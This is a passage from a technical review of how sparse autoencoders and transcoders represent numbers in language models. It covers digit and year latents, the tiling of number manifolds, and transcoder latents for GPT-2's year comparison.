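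But how well the compromise works depends on which circles the model has. Digit latents would miss 12% of the variance on a circle of period 50 and 59% on a circle of period 20. On the circle of period 20, a number's position depends on its units digit and on whether its tens digit is odd or even, so 17 and 27 are at opposite points. A units latent fires on both numbers, so it cannot separate them. A tens latent fires on ten consecutive numbers, which span half the circle, and it can only write their average.

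These periods could therefore show which kind of dictionary an autoencoder has learned. The test would be to fit circles to a model's number vectors and measure how much of each circle remains in the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the reconstruction kept all of the circle of period 10 but only about 41% of the circle of period 20, the autoencoder would probably have learned plain digit latents, since coordinates and single-number latents would preserve both circles. Llama 3.1 8B seems suitable for this test because the probes in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* fit well at periods 20 and 50 as well as at 2, 5 and 10, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes two addition neurons with a period of 100.

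The analysis so far covers only what the decoder can output. The encoder must also activate each latent on the right numbers, which is harder for some latents than for others. Under the table's assumptions, the vector for 47 has a cosine of 0.95 with the vectors for 37 and 57, but only 0.28 with those for 46 and 48. A latent for 47 would therefore need a high threshold. If the threshold were slightly too low, the latent would also fire on 37 and 57, but not on 46 or 48.

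A latent for the range 40 to 49 is also possible. Its encoder can point at the middle of the range on the circle of period 100. This gives values of at least 0.960 inside the range and at most 0.941 outside it. With a JumpReLU threshold between those values, the latent's activation varies by only 4% within the range. With ReLU and a bias of −0.95, the activation would be nearly five times as large in the middle as at the ends. When a latent has a JumpReLU threshold, a flat tuning curve is therefore weak evidence for separate digit circles, because a smooth circle would produce almost the same curve.

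### When tiling takes latents from rarer concepts

Tiling means covering a manifold with latents that each respond to a limited part of it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent fired on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly each time. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents, which fits the shrinking gains calculated above.

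Their concern is the width that tiling uses up. A latent spent on a finer division of a common circle is not available for a rare concept that has no latent yet. Michaud and colleagues model training as a problem of allocation. Concept $i$ appears on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ latents, and the autoencoder minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = F$$

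where $F$ is the width of the dictionary and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on concept $i$. The formula assumes that each latent serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy subspaces at right angles to one another. Neither assumption is quite true of real autoencoders, as the paper acknowledges.

For an ordinary one-dimensional concept, such as Arabic script, the loss drops once, when the concept gets its first latent. If all concepts are like this, the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the $F$ most frequent. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling with each further latent. Michaud and colleagues assume that this loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and that the frequencies of concepts, ranked from most to least common, fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

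- If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, manifolds stop rewarding extra latents early enough, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to $F$.
- If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the number found grows only as $F^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so an ever smaller share of a wider dictionary goes to new concepts.

One manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most frequent concept was a manifold and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million concepts.

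This splitting has a limit for whole numbers. Once each number from 0 to 99 has its own latent, another latent cannot make the reconstruction of the helix more accurate or sparser. Even a latent for every number from 0 to 999 would take up only about 3% of a dictionary of 32,000 latents, and about 0.003% of one with 30 million. The total could be larger, though still finite, if a model represents 47 differently as a price, an age and part of a date.

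The same model can be used to estimate which numbers should get their own latents. Suppose a dictionary already has digit latents and $\lambda$ is 0.1. With the circles from the table, adding a latent for 47 would lower the loss by about 0.10 per appearance of 47, while adding the first latent for an ordinary concept of length 1 would lower it by 0.9 per appearance of that concept. The latent for 47 is therefore the better use of width only if 47 appears more than about nine times as often as the concept. We should expect common numbers to get their own latents first, with digit latents covering the rest, and more numbers to get their own as dictionaries grow. This estimate ignores the line and treats all circles as the same size, so the predicted order is more reliable than the factor of nine.

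### Whether real autoencoders tile without limit

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders are in the harmful regime. To estimate $\alpha$, they looked at how often latents fire in two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Firing rates fell with frequency rank with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpret as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes give an $\alpha$ of −0.26 and −0.43. Any positive $\beta$ is larger than both values, which would put the autoencoders in the harmless regime. They also warn that latent frequencies may not match concept frequencies, partly because tiling itself would distort the latent frequencies. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

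The value of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. That is below the speculative estimates of $\alpha$, so manifolds like these could take up most of a dictionary's latents. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped early, and the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents for a $d$-dimensional manifold. This suggests two half-axis latents for each dimension. Michaud and colleagues regard varying distance as more realistic, since concepts usually vary in intensity, and consider this the best argument against unlimited tiling.

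The likely cause is the encoder. If a ReLU latent responds to a point at distance 0.5 in its own direction, its threshold must be below 0.5. At distance 2, the same latent fires on every point within 75° of its direction. It therefore can't respond to only a narrow arc, and without narrow arcs tiling loses its advantage.

This argument does not apply to every type of autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, whereas TopK latents divide the space by angle. Ignoring biases, doubling a vector's length doubles every value that TopK ranks, so their order doesn't change. A TopK latent could therefore fire only on a narrow arc at any distance from the origin. Michaud and colleagues found the plateau for ReLU and JumpReLU, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK. If the size of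 a number's circle hardly varies from one text to another, the hollow sphere is the better comparison.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs of tiling. If many latents share a small manifold, their decoder directions should nearly coincide. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such close neighbours. In some of the autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one autoencoder they examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits and single letters. They wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a manifold and then lost some of the tiles because removing them lowered the sparsity penalty.

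However, this check would miss most digit latents. When the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 are combined with equal radii, the directions for neighbouring digits such as 7 and 8 have a cosine of only 0.04, so a dictionary without near-duplicates may still divide numbers by digit. The absence of near-duplicates is better evidence against a complete set of single-number latents, because the directions for neighbouring numbers would then have a cosine of about 0.95.

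### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Deciding whether an autoencoder has kept a manifold together requires a definition. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define subspace capture, which corresponds to compact capture. An autoencoder captures a manifold $M$ with precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ latents such that

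$$\Big\|\,x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i\,\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on } M$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the manifold. It is 2 for a circle, even though a single angle specifies a point on it, and 8 for the number helix. Capture requires the same group of latents to reconstruct every point. Ten latents that perfectly reconstruct the ten units digits do not count, because there are too many of them and each helps reconstruct only one digit.

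The literal definition is too strict for an ordinary autoencoder, whose latents cannot have negative activations. Two such latents reach only the part of the plane between their directions. A full circle around the origin needs at least three latents, or four if each one covers the positive or negative half of an axis. The decoder bias cannot make up for this by shifting the circle, because it applies to every token, including those with no number. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for allowing negative activations in its method. The half-axis solution still fits the idea of compact capture, since a small fixed group of latents serves as coordinates for the whole curve.

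When an autoencoder gives a manifold more latents than it has dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues expect it to start tiling the manifold. They distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, so nearly disjoint sets of latents fire on different parts of the manifold. In dilution, several partly redundant latents fire on every point and the sets for neighbouring points overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Latents should fire together under capture, exclude one another under shattering and show a mixture of the two under dilution. These co-activation patterns can also help to regroup the pieces of a manifold afterwards.

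The literature uses "shattering" inconsistently. The paper's main text and its appendix on tiling use it to mean highly selective latents that rarely fire together. The caption to its synthetic experiment uses it for broadly shared latents and a manifold spread across unrelated groups. The accompanying blog post, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, defines it as a unique latent for every point. The blog post's definition is an extreme case of the main text's, but the caption describes nearly the opposite behaviour, since a broadly shared latent is not selective. Only the main text's definition clearly separates shattering from dilution.

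A dictionary with one latent per number shatters the helix in both the main text's sense and the blog's. Digit latents are harder to classify. Only one of the ten units latents fires at a time, and likewise for the ten tens latents, but any units latent can fire with any tens latent. This mixture resembles dilution if the helix counts as one manifold, but if the tens and the units count as two manifolds, the same dictionary shatters both. An autoencoder reported to dilute the numbers could therefore still describe them in an orderly way by their digits. Checking this would require plotting the individual latents, as Bhalla and colleagues did for years in Llama 3.1 8B.

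The labels also don't show whether the model has a continuous curve. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's vectors between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and saw next-token probabilities change smoothly. This is fairly weak evidence for a continuous manifold, because a model that mixes two separate states can also shift its output gradually. If the weekdays are separate states, as the experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest, the word "shattering" is misleading.

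### What the capture theorem assumes

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from four conditions. The manifold must lie in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, and the dictionary must already contain $k$ latents whose directions span exactly that space. The absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$, so that no two overlap much. The autoencoder must reconstruct the manifold with a small error. Under these conditions, the $k$ latents alone reconstruct the manifold with an error of about the same size.

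The result applies to an idealised encoder that chooses latents one at a time, by how much of the remaining vector each explains, and then refits their activations. A real autoencoder computes all its activations in one step, and Bhalla and colleagues note that the two may differ.

For a circle, the limit on the absolute cosine is 1/3, and no more than two directions in a plane can satisfy it. Ten digit latents violate it because neighbours on the period-10 circle have a cosine of 0.81, and half-axis latents violate it because opposite directions have a cosine of −1. For the eight dimensions of the helix, the limit is only 1/15. The theorem therefore does not apply to dictionaries that tile the circle, or to those with the opposite pairs that an ordinary autoencoder needs to cover it. It shows that good coordinates would be enough if a dictionary contained them and no similar latents, but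 not that training would produce such a dictionary. The calculations above suggest that an L1 penalty would push training away from one.

### The synthetic benchmark

To see which regime occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, with six variants of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They placed the manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, rescaled them to the same average size, and made each data point by adding one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million data points, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents.

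Their main score measures capture directly. For each manifold, they kept about as many latents as the manifold has dimensions, choosing those whose directions explained the most variance. They then silenced all the others and measured how well the remaining activity reconstructed the manifold's contribution. The score was highest at about four active latents and lower with fewer or more. Bhalla and colleagues describe a progression from shattering (in the caption's sense) with few active latents, through capture, to dilution with many.

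The decline at the upper end shows that relaxing sparsity is not enough to restore the helix's coordinates. A looser limit gives an autoencoder enough active latents for them, but TopK does not penalise latents within the limit, so training does not favour leaving any unused. With 25 active latents for four manifolds, the autoencoder can rebuild the same region in several overlapping ways, and each latent becomes less specific.

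It is less certain that the peak at four active latents represents real capture. Judging by their shapes, the manifolds occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so coordinates for four manifolds would need about ten active latents. With only four active latents, each manifold gets one on average, and a single latent cannot give a position in two or three dimensions. Elsewhere in the same paper, the groups of latents that belong together are clearest at 8 to 16 active latents, which agrees better with the estimate of ten. The benchmark supports a favourable range, but where that range lies depends on the measure.

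Another of the paper's measures would miss number-specific latents. Bhalla and colleagues count the latents used to represent a manifold, but include only those that fire on at least 10% of its points. A latent for one number out of a hundred fires on 1%, so a perfectly shattered number code would get a count of zero, and digit latents would only just qualify.

The artificial manifolds are also continuous and evenly sampled, whereas numbers are discrete and some are much more common than others. Both differences favour latents for particular numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B itself, Bhalla and colleagues report that the autoencoders they trained are in the dilution regime.

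### How much of the division comes from the method

Fel and colleagues argue that the division comes mostly from the method. Their alternative groups directions into blocks and limits only the number of active blocks, so all the coordinates within an active block can be used together. On artificial data similar to Bhalla's, one block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of a manifold, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts only one block per manifold. In an ordinary autoencoder, a block is a single direction, which cannot account for more than half the variance of a circle.

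In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, recording which latents are active takes 15 bits for one latent, 29 for two and about 105 for eight. A sparsity penalty that approximates this bit count favors one latent for a specific number over eight latents for separate coordinates. If the eight coordinates form a block, the block needs to be identified only once. The coordinates' values also take bits to record, but Fel and colleagues still found that blocks of two to four dimensions took fewer bits than single directions in the image model DINOv3.

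Fel and colleagues apply the argument to InceptionV1, an older image model in which researchers had found neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. Sparse autoencoders trained on it assign a different latent to each range of orientations, while a single block covers the whole circle. They call the many latents an artefact of the method. But the model's own curve neurons also divide up the orientations, though more coarsely, and they formed without a sparsity penalty on a dictionary. The activations can therefore form a continuous circle while different neurons respond to different parts of it. For numbers, this means that we can't determine how a model's MLP layers compute with its vectors from the shape of those vectors alone.

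Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take a more favourable view of ordinary dictionaries. They prove that if a model's vectors are exact sparse sums of "atomic" features, the most efficient dictionary is unique and consists of those features. One condition is that, for any set of features that can be active together, the activations must not all fall within a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Whether the numbers 0 to 99 on an ideal helix meet this condition depends on what counts as a feature. If each number is its own feature, only one is active at a time and its activation only has to be above zero, so the condition holds. If the coordinates are the features, several are active together but take only a hundred combinations of values, so the condition fails. The theorem therefore favours single-number latents for these hundred vectors.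 Half-axis coordinates also reconstruct the vectors exactly, as the table above shows, but they do not count as efficient because they need up to eight active latents instead of one. This preference comes from counting active latents and does not show that the model stores each number separately.

Experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest, however, that some of this division reverses as the dictionary grows. They trained TopK autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. As the dictionary grew, a latent for texts beginning with "a" first lost many of its examples to latents for longer prefixes such as "ab", then recovered them in the largest dictionaries. The loss disappeared when the smaller autoencoders were allowed as many active latents as the largest ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that such splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit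 on active latents. If number latents behave the same way, a latent for numbers ending in 7 that has split into latents for 7, 17 and 27 should reappear when the limit is relaxed, even if the dictionary stays the same size.

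## The number latents that sparse autoencoders learn

The arithmetic of sparsity predicts digit latents in dictionaries of limited width and more single-number latents in wider ones. Published measurements give some support to the first prediction, since researchers have found digit latents in a small autoencoder trained almost entirely on numbers and in much larger ones trained on ordinary text. The second is untested, because nobody seems to have counted the number latents in any dictionary.

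### Last-digit latents in Pythia-1.4B

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn a token into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 12 into 13. In Pythia-1.4B, the head that does this best can work from the output of the first MLP layer. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on that output to find which part of a number's vector the head uses.

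The model saw one token at a time, without surrounding text, so each token had one vector. The tokens included about 1,000 number tokens, covering 0 to 500 with and without a leading space, and far fewer words, which were number words, ordinals, days, months and similar sequences. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents and an L1 penalty ($\lambda = 0.3$) on 90% of the tokens and kept 10% for validation.

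To find each number's most important latent, they removed one latent at a time from the number's reconstruction, passed the result through the successor head, and picked the latent whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. They then grouped the numbers from 0 to 99 by last digit. On average, a single latent was the most important one for 58.5% of the numbers in a group. This latent typically fired strongly only on numbers with that last digit. Its decoder direction, passed through the head on its own, also raised the scores of the numbers that come next. For example, the direction for 7 raised the scores of 8, 18, 28 and so on.

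This procedure keeps only one latent per number. A latent for the forties would be missed if it came second on every number from 40 to 49. The paper also doesn't classify the most important latents of the other four numbers in each group. They could be latents for single numbers or second latents for the same digit. The published activation maps average over 100 training runs, which may make the latents look more complete than they are. If a latent fired on 7, 27 and 57 in one run and on 17, 37 and 47 in another, the average would show a band covering all six.

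The division by last digit does not seem to come from the autoencoder alone. Gould and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the last digit from the same vectors, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with those of the digit latents. They also examined the 16 neurons in the MLP layer whose removal most impaired incrementing, and the most common pattern was a spike in activation at every tenth number. The autoencoder's penalty did not shape these neurons, so they are better evidence than the probe that the model itself separates numbers by last digit. The same bands appeared in Pythia-2.8B and a medium-sized GPT-2 model without retuning of the autoencoder.

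### Number words, months and days

Gould and colleagues looked only at the latents for number tokens because the training set contained so few words. They tested whether these latents also apply to words by editing vectors and reading the head's output, but did not check whether the latents activate on words. In one test, they took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the direction for 5 and added the direction for 7. The head then favoured "eighth", as expected if "fifth" and 5 share a representation.

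The results varied by type of word. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, although months needed an edit twice as strong. It also worked for many number words and ordinals, but failed for days of the week and letters. Even among months the match was uneven, since the direction for 1 behaved like November, the eleventh month, rather than January.

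Although the digit latents fail on weekdays, a separate experiment by Gould and colleagues suggests that the model has a shared code for position, which these latents cover only in part. The researchers trained a linear map to split each vector into a part for position and a part for type of sequence. They then combined the position of one token with the type of another, for example "second" with "weekday" to get "Tuesday". This gave the right token for every pair in the held-out set. However, the map had an advantage over the digit latents because it had seen other pairs from the same sequences in training.

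Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed, even for ordinary numbers. When Gould and colleagues replaced the 5 in 35 with a 3, the head gave a higher score to a number in the forties than to one in the thirties. A similar jump of ten occurred in two thirds of the downward edits for 20 to 29. The head generally gives higher scores to numbers larger than its input, but the digit directions do not produce this pattern when passed through the head on their own. The head must therefore also use information about size that the digit latents lack. A latent for magnitude could supply it, but the paper does not report one.

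### Training on numbers alone

This dictionary had 512 latents for 501 numbers, or about one for each number. The L1 penalty should favour giving each number its own latent, at least on an ideal helix. Yet single-number latents cannot have been dominant for most numbers. If 47 had its own latent, removing it should badly damage the prediction of 48, so it would have ranked as the most important latent for 47.

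One possible reason is that the encoder needs a precise threshold to keep a latent for 47 from also firing on 37 and 57. About 900 training examples may be too few to learn such a threshold for every number. This explanation is a guess, and the first MLP layer's output may not have the proportions of the ideal helix.

The training set also makes the result hard to apply to other autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text has to divide its latents among thousands of concepts, while this one could use almost all of them for numbers. Every number appeared equally often, but some are far more common in ordinary text. The tokens also had no context, so the autoencoder could not have learned a latent for prices or dates. Gould and colleagues considered a more balanced set, but it would have left them with less data, and the autoencoder failed on the validation tokens when it had too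 little. Their experiment shows that an autoencoder can find digit latents, but we need one trained on ordinary text to know whether this normally happens.

### Year latents in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues come closest to that test. They trained 25 autoencoders of five types on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19, using 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. Each autoencoder had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Their main analysis used the 16 autoencoders with an explained variance above 0.85.

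They then ran template sentences through the model, varying one quantity at a time, and always took the vector from the last token. The quantities included 99 ages ("They are 47 years old."), 150 temperatures and 199 years. The ages and the temperatures each formed a line, and the years formed a helix. The paper shows tuning curves only for years, colour hue and sentence length. Curves for age or temperature would describe whatever the model has carried forward from the number to a later token, because those sentences end in a full stop or the word "outside".

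Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten strongest latents of each autoencoder across calendar years. Most autoencoders had latents for the last digit, which peaked once every ten years, and other latents that carried information about the decade. These latents look much like the dictionary of tens and units that the sparsity arithmetic favours when width is limited. The pattern recurred across different types of autoencoder, even though their individual decoder directions matched poorly overall. The autoencoders agreed much better when Bhalla and colleagues compared only their activations on one manifold.

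However, tokenization could explain the year latents more simply. Llama 3.1 8B tokenizes 1987 as 198 followed by 7, and the vector comes from the last token, the 7. A latent that peaks every ten years may only be detecting that token, and a decade latent may be detecting the 198 before it. The helix suggests that the model has combined the two parts by layer 19, but the digit latents could still come from the tokens. Repeating the measurement on numbers below 1,000, at the number's own token, would settle this, because each of those numbers is a single token in Llama.

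### Why Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution

The main evidence for dilution comes from the capture score, which Bhalla and colleagues also used on their artificial manifolds. In Llama, the score kept improving as they allowed more latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. They also describe the tuning curves as smooth and overlapping, with several latents covering the same region.

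The paper gives no measurements specific to numbers for these descriptions. Its capture score is an average over all manifolds, including colours and geography, and over all types of autoencoder. It does not report how many years a typical latent covers or how many latents cover the years in total. It mentions that dilution often takes about ten times as many latents as a manifold has dimensions, but as a general description, not a result for Llama.

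The paper's formal definition depends on which latents fire together. Bhalla and colleagues fit a coupling $J_{ab}$ for each pair of latents. It is positive if the two fire together more often than the rest of the dictionary would explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For a group $G$ of latents, they average the signs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{2}{|G|\,(|G|-1)} \sum_{a<b} \text{sign}(J_{ab})$$

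A group much larger than the manifold's dimension counts as shattered if $\rho$ is at or below $-\tau$ and as diluted if $\rho$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The definition does not set a value for the threshold $\tau$. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues report a mixture of signs but no values of $\rho$.

The label for a dictionary of digit latents can depend on $\tau$. Suppose a dictionary represents 200 consecutive years with ten latents for the last digit and 20 for the decade. Two latents from the same set never fire together, so the 235 pairs within the sets have negative coupling. The other 200 pairs combine a digit with a decade. If every year is equally common, the latents in these pairs fire independently and their coupling is zero. $\rho$ is therefore $-235/435$, or about −0.54, which counts as dilution if $\tau$ is 0.6 and shattering if $\tau$ is 0.5. The dictionary would need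 30 latents for a helix that occupies only a few dimensions, so its capture score would level off late too.

Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the worst case for interpretation because the latents then have no coherent organisation. That judgement may be too pessimistic for representations of years, since the latents for decades and last digits are easy to interpret. Ten curves per autoencoder are too few to show how much redundancy remains beyond these two sets, so that question is still open.

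### Number latents in open dictionaries

Anyone can search two large public collections of sparse autoencoders for number latents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model, and *Llama Scope* (He and colleagues) covers Llama 3.1 8B. There seems to be no published count of the digit, range-specific or number-specific latents in either collection, and no report of a single latent that tracks magnitude, although papers on other subjects may contain one.

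Number latents are easy to find on Neuronpedia, a website that has a page for each latent in many open dictionaries. Most pages have short labels written by a language model. A latent in layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "references to numbers and quantities". A latent in layer 34 of Gemma 2 27B has a longer description, which mentions individual digits and numbers in code or technical text. One in layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B has two labels, "numbers and specific terms" and "digits and ranges", both written by the same labelling model.

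These labels are too vague for a count. A latent for "numbers and quantities" might fire equally on all numbers, more strongly on larger ones or mostly on small ones. More specific labels can be misleading. Neuronpedia labels one transcoder latent in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B "the number 1 followed by another digit", "number one" and "1". Gemma 2 reads each digit as a separate token and processes text from left to right, so its vector on a 1 cannot depend on the next digit. If the latent fires on the 1 itself, the longest label describes where 1s usually occur rather than what makes the latent fire.

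Some latents respond to what a number is used for. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) lists one for amounts of money, which fires on a currency followed by a number, and another for numbers that identify a series, class, size, district or year. Neither latent's label mentions the number's value. If many number latents are like this, only a small share of the dictionary's number latents may encode value, and searching the labels for the word "number" would greatly overestimate that share.

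The effect of dictionary width is also unknown. The nearest example concerns digits as characters. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a finding by Bricken and colleagues that a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split in larger dictionaries into latents for its digits, letters and ASCII characters. The latents would have to split much further to separate 7 from 8, or 47 from 57. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of two widths but do not compare how many year latents each has.

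### What a count would need to measure

The most useful starting point would be Llama Scope, because Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for every number from 0 to 999. A researcher could place each number in several contexts, such as prices, ages and page numbers, and average each latent's activation over them. This gives a tuning curve for the number's value and also shows which latents depend on context. Two simple properties of the curve then separate most of the candidates: how many numbers the latent fires on, and how many unbroken runs those numbers form. For ideal latents, the values would be:

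| What the latent responds to | Numbers it fires on | Unbroken runs |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, or any number at all | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Last digit is 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Tens digit is 4 | 100 | 10 |
| 400 to 499 | 100 | 1 |
| 40 to 49 | 10 | 1 |
| 47 | 1 | 1 |

The first row also requires checking whether the latent's activation rises with the number, since only a magnitude latent's would. Such a latent need not be dense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens, and a latent could fire on every number in ordinary text without coming near that. If no magnitude latent is found, the model may still have a direction for value, since a weighted sum of range latents can approximate one. The fourth row is also ambiguous. Below 1,000, a latent for the hundreds digit 4 and one for the range 400 to 499 would fire on the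 same numbers, so distinguishing them requires longer numbers.

Existing methods cover parts of this task. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counted latents in GPT-2 small that respond mainly to one word and its variants, judging each latent by its 20 strongest activations, and found that 1.48% qualify. Applied to numbers, this test could mistake a range latent for a single-number latent, because a latent that responds to 40 through 49 but peaks at 45 might have its 20 strongest activations all on 45. Using each latent's whole tuning curve avoids this problem. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) used tuning curves to find latents for the number of characters in a line, keeping those whose curves were smooth and varied strongly with the count. A search for number latents would have to drop the smoothness requirement, which would exclude both digit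 latents and single-number latents.

Real digit latents will also miss some numbers and fire on others by mistake. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured these errors for latents that detect a word's first letter. For each letter, it trained a linear probe and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. It then calculated the latent's precision, the share of its firings that are correct, and its recall, the share of words starting with that letter on which it fires. Autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 showed the opposite pattern.

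The same scores for "ends in 7" would help show the effect of dictionary width. If a wider dictionary gives 47 its own latent, the latent for numbers ending in 7 may stop firing on 47, which would lower its recall. But a tighter limit on active latents could also lower recall, even at the same width, so a comparison between Llama Scope's two widths would have to hold L0 constant. It should also repeat the latent count in dictionaries trained from different random initializations, because individual latents vary between training runs.

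## Transcoder latents for comparing years in GPT-2

A transcoder describes what an MLP layer does, so researchers can compare its latents with the layer's neurons. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, suits this comparison because Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had already traced how its neurons compare two years.

The prompts follow the pattern "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", so any number above 32 is a sensible next token. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so the last two digits form one token. A latent that responds to every start year ending in 1 therefore cannot just be detecting the token "1", as the year latents in Llama might have been.

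The main score is the probability difference. If the start year is $y$ and $p_z$ is the probability the model gives to end year $z$, it is

$$\sum_{z>y} p_z - \sum_{z\le y} p_z$$

GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. The probabilities rise sharply just after the start year and drop 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because GPT-2 has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

### What the neurons do

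To find the parts responsible, Hanna and colleagues replaced one component's input at a time with its input from a prompt whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, and the probability difference falls. A few attention heads carry the start year to the final token, where MLP layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) do most of the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 directly raise the scores of later years. Layer 11 mostly raises the 50 or so years after the start, and layer 8 works mainly through the layers above it. When only these heads and layers received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the probability difference was still 72.7%.

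The researchers then tested each of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10. Most had almost no effect, and none could do the comparison alone. A neuron $i$ changes the score of end year $z$ by approximately

$$s_i(y,z) = a_i(y)\,\langle d_i, u_z\rangle$$

where $a_i(y)$ is its activation for start year $y$, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and $u_z$ is the direction the model uses to score $z$. The start year affects only the size of the contribution. If a neuron raises 50 and lowers 20 when the start year is 10, it cannot raise 20 and lower 10 for some other start year. The cutoff has to come from adding up many neurons. The ten most important gave a rough version of it, and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

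The individual neurons behave quite differently. The fourth most important one raises late years for almost any start year. The third most important contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a clear effect elsewhere. GPT-2's neurons therefore already show some dependence on ranges before anyone trains a sparse dictionary on the model.

When Hanna and colleagues plotted the input to these MLP layers along its two main directions of variation, the start years also formed a curve, running clockwise in order. But removing those directions barely changed GPT-2's performance. Even removing all linearly extractable information about the start year from the attention heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The comparison apparently uses more than the visible curve, so a dictionary that reconstructed the curve perfectly might still miss part of the mechanism.

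### Why sparsity favours ranges here

The formula for a neuron also holds for a transcoder latent, with the decoder direction as $d_i$, so it can be used to calculate how well different kinds of latent could compare years in an idealised case. This case is a table of 100 start years by 100 end years, in which every end year after the start year gets the same bonus. Only differences between end years affect the probabilities, so each row's average can be ignored.

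No ten units can reproduce more than about 94% of this table's variation, a limit given by the singular value decomposition. The activations of units that reach this limit rise and fall in waves across the whole range of start years, so nearly all ten are active on every prompt. Most of these units also need negative activations, which latents cannot have. Ten range-specific latents, each equally active for every start year in one decade, reproduce about 91% of the variation with only one active at a time.

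A sparsity penalty should therefore favour range-specific latents for this task, whether or not GPT-2's own neurons work that way. Dividing the number helix into ranges loses the units digit, but in a comparison that digit matters only near the cutoff. A latent for the 1710s produces the same pattern of end years for 1711 and 1719, which is wrong only for a few years around the boundary. A more precise boundary requires further latents that distinguish the years within a decade.

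### A transcoder for one layer

Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder on GPT-2's MLP layer 10. They ran the model on 100 of these prompts and picked out the latents whose activations varied most between them. For each latent they drew two curves. One shows how strongly each start year activates the latent, as estimated from the model's weights, and the other shows how much the latent promotes or suppresses each end year. Together the curves describe a rule, such as "for start years in this range, favour end years in that one". The rule helps with the comparison if the favoured end years are later than the start years that activate the latent.

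The researchers also compared equal numbers of latents and neurons. They kept only the top few latents or the top few neurons in the layer, silenced the rest, and measured how well the model still did the task. With fewer than 24 units, the model did better with latents than with neurons. Performance with latents then dropped when latent 5315 was added.

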